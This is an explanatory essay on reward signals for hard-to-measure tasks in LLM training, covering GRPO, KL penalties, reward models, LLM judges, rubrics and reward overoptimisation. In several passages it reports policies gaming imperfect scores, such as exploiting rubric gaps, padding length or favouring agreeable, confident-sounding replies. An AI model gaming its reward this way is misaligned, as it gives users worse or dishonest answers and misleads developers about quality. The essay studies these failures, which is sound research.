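# Reward signals for hard-to-measure tasks and the quality of what trained models produce

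## What a reward does in training, and why some tasks are hard to score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Developers shape those probabilities in several stages, usually with reinforcement learning in the later ones. The model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can compute the reward for a sum. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a story, a piece of medical advice or a research plan, so developers train on a stand-in, or proxy. The quality of the resulting work depends on how closely the proxy tracks the quality people want.

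### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of each next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text, which is different from answering a question. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, scraps of a news calendar and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

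The second stage is imitation, also known as instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The drawback of imitation is that a person or another model must first write each good answer.

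Reinforcement learning removes that requirement and needs only a way to score answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

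### One update, worked through

A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the group's average reward.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224. Each answer's advantage, the quantity used to update the policy, is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. For the answer that scored 0.8, that is 0.3 / 0.224, or about 1.34. If all four scores were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same.

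| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward, second case | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Advantage in both cases | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages or the update, because an answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. The best of four poor answers is therefore reinforced as strongly as the best of four excellent ones.

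*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect. When most answers fail, as happens early in training or on hard problems, GRPO reinforces wrong answers that are less bad than the others in their group. CoRPO stops the baseline from falling below a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four answers in the second case would have a negative advantage. The method needs a pass mark that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the paper restricts it to tasks where correctness is objective.

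If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how learning therefore stalls when the answers in a group are too alike.

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in an answer, and a negative one lowers it. In the usual version, each answer gets one reward and every token in it gets the same advantage, so training does not distinguish a story's good opening from its weak ending. Clipping keeps each update small. At a common setting, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by 20 per cent.

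### Keeping the policy near its start

Thousands of such updates can move the policy far from the starting model, and the reward may not measure much of what made that model useful, such as its grammar and general knowledge. Developers measure the drift with KL divergence. They draw answers from the trained policy, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and average the differences. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If a prompt has only two possible answers, and training moves their probabilities from 50 per cent each to 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 99 and 1 it is about 0.64.

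The standard safeguard is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, where the developer picks β. In *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on these methods, Lambert derives the best policy under this objective. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the two answers in the example have rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, a β of 1 raises the probability of the better-scored one from 50 to about 65 per cent, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.8 per cent.

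The penalty depends only on distance from the reference model. It restrains improvements and deteriorations equally, so it can delay overoptimisation (the proxy rising while real quality falls) but can't correct the reward. Its weight, β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. Lambert links its shrinking role to the use of mechanical checks, which are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned scores. That is a reason to drop the penalty for arithmetic, but a poor reason to drop it for stories, because their quality is hard to check mechanically.

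### Tasks with a check and tasks without

If a model is asked for 17 + 25, a program can compare its reply with 42. This is a verifiable reward, which comes from a mechanical check against a known answer or a suite of tests. To train R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format so that a rule could check it, ran the model's code against test cases, and added a reward for laying out the response correctly. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The run took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million graded answers, which is more than any panel of people could have marked.

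Such checks work because some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to verify than to solve, an asymmetry Wei describes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Even on these tasks, correct results may be so rare at first that the policy seldom receives a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. For example, a correct final number gets full marks even if the working is muddled.

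A request for a short story has no single correct answer to check against, and neither does a request for advice to a patient who wants to stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) represents the true goal of such a task as a hidden function Q(x, y), the quality of answer y to prompt x, for which no verifier exists. Ye and Benton (2026) call these tasks "fuzzy" in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Developers instead score answers with a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, or with a rubric, a list of criteria for another model to mark. Four separate difficulties make it hard to get the score right.

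**Open-ended answers can succeed or fail in different ways.** *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) warns against treating different kinds of failure as the same outcome. Suppose one reply to the dizzy patient rates 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and another the reverse. With equal weights, both score 0.6 and GRPO favours neither. If accuracy counts double, they score 0.7 and 0.5, which pushes the policy towards accurate but unclear advice. Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice determines what training reinforces.

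**Experts disagree.** In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a model's reply to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases. Little of this came from some physicians grading more harshly than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in the marks and the criterion for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent was tied to neither. Most cases had only two graders, so that remainder mixes real differences of opinion about a case with each physician's inconsistency from day to day. The odds of a split were about two and a half times higher when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, so some of the disagreement seems avoidable.

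Inconsistent grading matters more in training than in a school exam, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. When Ye and Benton had a strong model grade the same story repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Noise that large can easily reorder four stories that deserve 70, 72, 74 and 76, and GRPO will still scale the resulting scores into a full-sized update.

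Some tasks are hard to score because faults appear only after the work is carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took research ideas that experts had already scored on paper, 24 from a language model and 19 from human researchers, and paid 43 researchers to carry them out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Before execution, the model's ideas scored higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8. Afterward, they fell to 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With so few projects, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but the difference in how much their scores changed is. A reward based on the initial scores would have reinforced ideas that turned out worse than expected. The model was from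 2024, and newer systems may well have better ideas, but scoring ideas before execution would still have this problem.

**Checking can take nearly as much work as doing.** A checker can't tell whether a summary of a field has left out an important study without knowing the field or reading it. For a research idea, the real check was the 103 hours spent carrying it out. Even a lighter review takes a lot of time at the scale of training. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent 52.5 minutes on each finished project. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the scores of their stand-in expert, a strong language model, they needed roughly 100,000 graded answers. At 52.5 minutes per answer, a human expert would need about 87,500 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work.

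A score with these flaws might still be good enough for a rough survey of quality. But training pushes the model to maximise the score, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### What success on verifiable tasks leaves open

DeepSeek's figures for R1 suggest that strong results in mathematics and programming do not guarantee strong results on tasks that are hard to score. During the stage of training focused on reasoning, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent. On two benchmarks in which a language model judges general replies, its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains on these benchmarks came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added reward models for general requests. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps,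 because with longer training the model might have learned to game the score. DeepSeek concluded that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem.

DeepSeek changed several things between stages, whereas Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. They trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. A copy trained on maths problems with a mechanical check scored 79.8 on a standard maths test, and one trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 79.2. On AlpacaEval, the maths-trained copy scored 29.9 and the chat-trained copy 61.2. The untrained model scored 4.3, so training on maths did improve conversation somewhat. That improvement levelled off, since another model of the same size,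 trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, reached only 30.3.

The 61.2 may not reflect what people prefer, because a language model assigned it and the reward came from a model of human preferences. Both models may favor the same qualities in a reply when people do not. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the results in the same order but gave much lower scores, 21.9 against 8.9. Yin and colleagues did not ask people which replies they preferred.

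## How judgements of quality are turned into one number

GRPO needs one number for each answer. For open-ended work, developers mainly get it by training a reward model on people's choices between answers, asking a language model for an overall grade, or having a language model mark the answer against a list of criteria and adding up the marks. Each method discards most of the information behind the number, such as a rater's reasons for a choice.

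### Reward models

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each out of 100. Developers therefore show raters a prompt with two answers and record which one the raters choose. The record usually leaves out why they chose it and how much better it was. Developers then take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train the model to score chosen answers above rejected ones.

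The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

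loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. The correction is nearly three times as strong in the second case. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss. For the same reason, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the first answer is better.

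If many raters compare A with B and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting score for A is ln(p/(1 − p)) higher than the score for B. When three out of four choose A, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Raters' failings affect the scores by changing p.

Suppose 90 per cent of attentive raters would choose A, which gives it a lead of 2.20 in the fitted score. If raters click at random 30 per cent of the time, A's share drops to 78 per cent and its lead to 1.27. A still ranks first, and more comparisons will average out the random clicks. But hurried raters also judge by what they can see without reading closely, such as length, headings and a confident tone. Suppose A is better by 0.5 on a careful reading, but B's length and polish add 0.8 to its score among hurried raters. Then 57 per cent of them choose B, and the fitted score puts B ahead by 0.3. More comparisons from the same raters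 would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that reward models tend to pick up. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) adds agreeableness, since an answer that agrees with the user can score higher without being better.

Disagreement among raters causes a different problem. If 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether every rater was close to undecided, or six in ten firmly wanted a brief answer and four in ten firmly wanted a detailed one. Opposing preferences can also cancel out. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set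 of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference.

### An overall grade from a judge

A developer can skip the comparisons and ask a capable language model for a grade. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the model gives a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) without being told what makes a response good. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek prompts its own trained judge to propose criteria suited to the question, weight them, analyse the answers step by step and only then assign a score from 1 to 10. The criteria and weights can therefore change from one grading to the next.

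On a ten-point scale, the noise that Ye and Benton found in repeated grades appears as an occasional error of a whole point. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. If all 16 deserve a 7 and the judge mistakenly gives one an 8, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The answer would also get 3.87 if it had deserved and received a 10.

Repeating the grading reduces this noise, and averaging four independent gradings halves its standard deviation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek tested its model as a judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Voting over six judgements raised accuracy from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent. The gain was largest on reasoning, from 84.3 to 89.2, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9.

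Repeating a judgement does not remove an error that the judge makes every time. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that judges are sensitive to the position and presentation of answers. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, the developer can easily correct for this by swapping the order and averaging the two results. A bias related to length is harder to correct, because swapping the order does not change how long the answers are. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, also suggests giving the judge examples of graded answers or a good reference answer, or using a jury of several models. A jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Wolfe warns that judges react to small details of their instructions, so developers should check the grades against human labels.

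A larger model is not always a better scorer. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) compares judges and reward models on four benchmarks of this kind. GPT-4o averaged 75.3 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 86.3, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama, averaged 90.9. Training did not always help so much, since Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 82.0 and plain Qwen3-8B, used as a judge without extra training, averaged 81.8. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are stronger. The benchmarks also use ready-made answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones, including some that its scorer has not encountered.

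Developers can also train a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models mark the same sample answers against a list of criteria, and the median mark on each criterion becomes the target. The judge receives one reward for filling in its form correctly and another for matching the targets. Its written reasoning doesn't affect the reward. Using the median removes one model's mistake, but if most of the models overrate long answers, the new judge will learn to do the same.

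### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the grade into parts. Somebody, often another language model, writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each a weight. A judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). With weights w and marks c, the formula that Gunjal and colleagues use is:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum of criterion scores, without the division. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research answers, also allows half marks. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as "matches the known answer". The main advantage of a rubric over a single overall grade is that a developer can see which criteria an answer met.

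Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights, so an answer loses points if it has those faults. The points earned should then be divided by the sum of the positive weights only. Otherwise, with one criterion worth 5 and one fault worth −1, an answer that met the criterion and avoided the fault would score 5/4 instead of 1.

Criteria that deduct points need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, each with a criterion worth −1. The medical one penalises an answer that "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. The chemistry one says that the answer must not make a certain wrong assumption, so a judge that applied it literally would take a point from every answer that avoided the mistake. In the training runs that used the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues reworded such criteria as merits, such as "The response avoids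 misinformation", with a positive weight of 0.9. The rubric-writing instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) require a negative criterion to name a flaw that the judge can observe, never the mere absence of something good, and require a higher mark always to mean a worse flaw.

Suppose the question from the earlier patient, who wants to stop a drug that makes her dizzy, comes with a rubric of five criteria. One reply is correct and three sentences long. Another fills a page and covers all five criteria, but falsely adds that if she misses a dose she can safely take two the next day.

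| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct reply | Long reply with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to stop suddenly without asking her doctor | 5 | met | met |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care | 4 | met | met |
| Advises standing up slowly | 3 | met | met |
| Explains why the drug can cause dizziness | 2 | not met | met |
| Mentions a lower dose or another drug | 2 | not met | met |
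| **Reward** | 16 in total | 12/16 = 0.75 | 16/16 = 1.00 |

The long reply scores higher because its two extra pieces of information add 4 points, while its false statement loses none, since no criterion concerns missed doses. Length isn't a criterion either, but a longer reply has more room to meet the criteria. If these were the only two replies in the group, the short one would have an advantage of −1 and the long one +1. Training would then make every token of the long reply more probable, including those in the dangerous sentence.

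A sixth criterion, "Tells her to double a dose", can be added with a negative weight. At −2, the long reply still wins, by 0.875 to 0.75. At −4 the two tie, and at −5 the long reply drops to 0.69 and loses. When Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics, their instructions allowed weights of up to 5 for merits but only −1 or −2 for faults. Whoever writes the rubric also has to anticipate the mistake, and policies can learn to exploit whatever the writer missed.

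### Testing rubrics against direct grades

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran the best-known comparison of these methods and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the answers during training.

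One study tested two ways of turning a judge's rubric assessments into one number. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10, so no one has to set numerical weights. Implicit aggregation did best overall, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of an overall grade, since nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

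The best rubric method improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with training on direct grades. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31 per cent. An earlier version of the paper by Gunjal and colleagues, from July 2025, gave a 28 per cent improvement on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts.

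The same model, gpt-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers against criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on direct grades also learned from gpt-4o-mini, so a general ability to score well with that grader can't explain the whole gap between it and the rubric-trained policy. But the rubric-trained policy had been trained to meet lists of criteria as gpt-4o-mini applies them, and HealthBench tests much the same skill. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence, because a program identified the chosen option and GPT-4o was used only when the program failed.

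The comparison also mixes two advantages. A judge giving a direct grade saw only the prompt and the answer, while the rubrics contained information from a reference answer. A second experiment helps to separate them. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Direct grade | 23.9 |
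| Grade given with a reference answer at hand | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric improved results by almost 8 points over a direct grade. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, and combining the two added roughly 4 more points. So criteria help, but much of the improvement comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

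In another set of runs, the rubric's descriptions of faults and its importance labels did not improve the score. The full rubric scored 37.2. Removing the faults left the score unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written descriptions of faults were too vague to catch real mistakes, because writing good ones requires predicting where the policy will go wrong.

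### What laboratories report using

Training on rubrics is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026). It also takes a lot of compute and time, because every answer needs at least one call to a judge, usually a large model, and training must wait for the result. With 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, marking each criterion separately takes 120 judgements per prompt.

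Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, described one such system in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For tasks such as creative writing, K2 produces several answers and then, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs to rank them. The critic works from three kinds of criteria:

- Core criteria apply broadly. They ask for clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
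- Prescriptive criteria target known tricks. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or explain why it is a good answer.
- Moonshot's staff write further criteria for particular kinds of instruction.

Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own judgement of quality, so the ranking doesn't follow a fixed formula. Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and expects the improvement in judgement to carry over to tasks whose results can't. That seems plausible for spotting a factual error in an essay, but less so for recognising that a story's ending is weak.

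Moonshot acknowledges that these criteria may favour answers that sound confident. The criteria discourage phrases like "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive recommendation, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Because the dizzy patient has not named her drug, an admission of doubt could be the most useful sentence in the reply.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended model judges to agents that write code, search the web and produce documents or other artefacts. The judges grade qualities such as visual appeal and whether the level of detail is right, and these grades supplement mechanical checks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy does not overfit to one.

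DeepSeek has moved the same way. Its V3 model graded its own open-ended answers by voting, and R1 used reward models near the end of training. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used a judge with a separate rubric for every prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped reward models that output only a number. On hard-to-measure tasks, the policy now judges its own answers, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both the answers and the judging. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. One weakness is that the model may approve its own mistakes. For example, if it wrongly believes that doubling a missed dose is safe, it may give that advice and then score it well.

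### Different answers with the same score

A reward model gives two answers equal scores if raters can't tell them apart, but also if half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A judge can give 7 out of 10 to an answer that is accurate but curt, or to one that is kind but vague. A rubric records a separate mark for each criterion, but the policy learns only from the total.

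A reply can meet or miss the five criteria in the table in 32 ways, which produce only 15 different totals. The short reply earned 12 points by meeting the first three. A reply that leaves out only the warning signs also earns 12. GRPO treats the two as equally good, although the second would not tell a patient who faints to get help. Raising the weight of the warning signs from 4 to 5 breaks that tie but creates another, between a reply that leaves out only the warning signs and one that leaves out only the advice not to stop suddenly. Weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would avoid ties, but a reply that met only the first criterion would then outscore one that met the other four.

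## Why raising an imperfect score can lower quality

A score that usually ranks answers correctly is a good training target only up to a point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, allowing each to differ from the starting model by a different amount, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

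Raising an imperfect score can lower quality for two main reasons. The first is selection on error. Every score is partly wrong, so the highest-scoring answers include many that the scorer has overrated. The second is misdirected effort, which can happen even without scoring mistakes. If the score leaves out some of what people value, a policy can raise the score by giving up those qualities.

### Choosing the luckiest errors

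Each answer's score is its quality plus an error. The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the scorer keeps the one it rates highest. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers will beat the average score by about 2.5 points, but only 1.25 of those points will come from quality and the rest from error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that the share of the lead that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the standard deviation of the error were 2 instead of 1, that share would drop from a half to a fifth.

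Selecting for higher scores still raises quality when the score includes this kind of luck, but by less than the score rises. In the example, quality rises by half a point for every extra point of score. No other independent error can push average quality below where it started either, because a good answer needs less luck than a bad one to reach a given score.

Very large errors can eliminate the gain, however. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If quality has much thinner tails, almost every extreme score comes from a huge error, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of unselected ones. A KL penalty may not prevent this. A policy could copy the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally give an answer that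 the scorer overrates enormously, which would raise the average reward while barely increasing the KL divergence. This can't happen with a rubric score between 0 and 1, because no answer can earn an enormous reward.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails when the reward model Starling 7B scored 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal. Errors that are independent of quality and have thin tails should not make quality fall, so they think the declines in earlier experiments came from errors that depend on quality, meaning that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features that people dislike.

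Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how this can happen. Suppose the answers in the training comparisons run from 100 to 300 words, and each extra 100 words adds a point of quality. The reward model learns that longer is better. Past 400 words, though, each extra 100 words lowers quality by a point. A policy that starts at 200 words, with a quality of 2, improves until it reaches 400 words and a quality of 4. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and by 800 words the score is 8 and quality is 0. The reward model scored every answer in its data correctly, but training moved the policy to answers unlike any of them.

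### The first measurements

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each pair, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of its choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because people's preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this gap.

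Gao and colleagues then raised the proxies' scores, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores. They defined a policy's distance from the starting policy, d, as the square root of its KL divergence from that policy. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound on the divergence. The expression equals about 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

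Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs and β how strongly it bends back down. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d. Solving each for d gives the peak:

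| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With best-of-n sampling, the whole gain in quality disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero distance, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

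These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge.

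With larger reward models, training could go further before quality began to fall. In reinforcement learning, β shrank as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in quality from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

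Changing the policy's size or adding a KL penalty made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The KL penalty acted like stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was no better than without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

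KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall.

The gold model is also a limitation because it's a neural network trained on a finite set of human choices, and the policy moves away from the answers in that set as well as from the proxy's data. A fall in the gold score therefore shows growing disagreement between two reward models, but people may not agree that the answers got worse. Errors that both models share would not show up. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment leaves out mistakes in the human labels, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. This makes the summarisation study important,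 since its falling curve came from human judgments.

### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

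√min(ln M, K)

While the divergence K is smaller than ln M, letting the policy move further can improve quality. Once K passes ln M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify which of the more distant answers are good. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which doubles the divergence worth allowing, from about 7 to about 14, but raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent. These figures omit another factor in the theory, the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt, which would lower both limits.

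To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √M. Because ln M explained 99.0 per cent, the exact shape is uncertain, though √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies better. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

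In practice, a limit on KL divergence should grow slowly with the amount of preference data a developer has. The formula does not explain why quality falls after the peak, because it describes a ceiling that levels off. The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the amount of data. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may come from covering more kinds of prompt. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, and did not train a policy or consult people.

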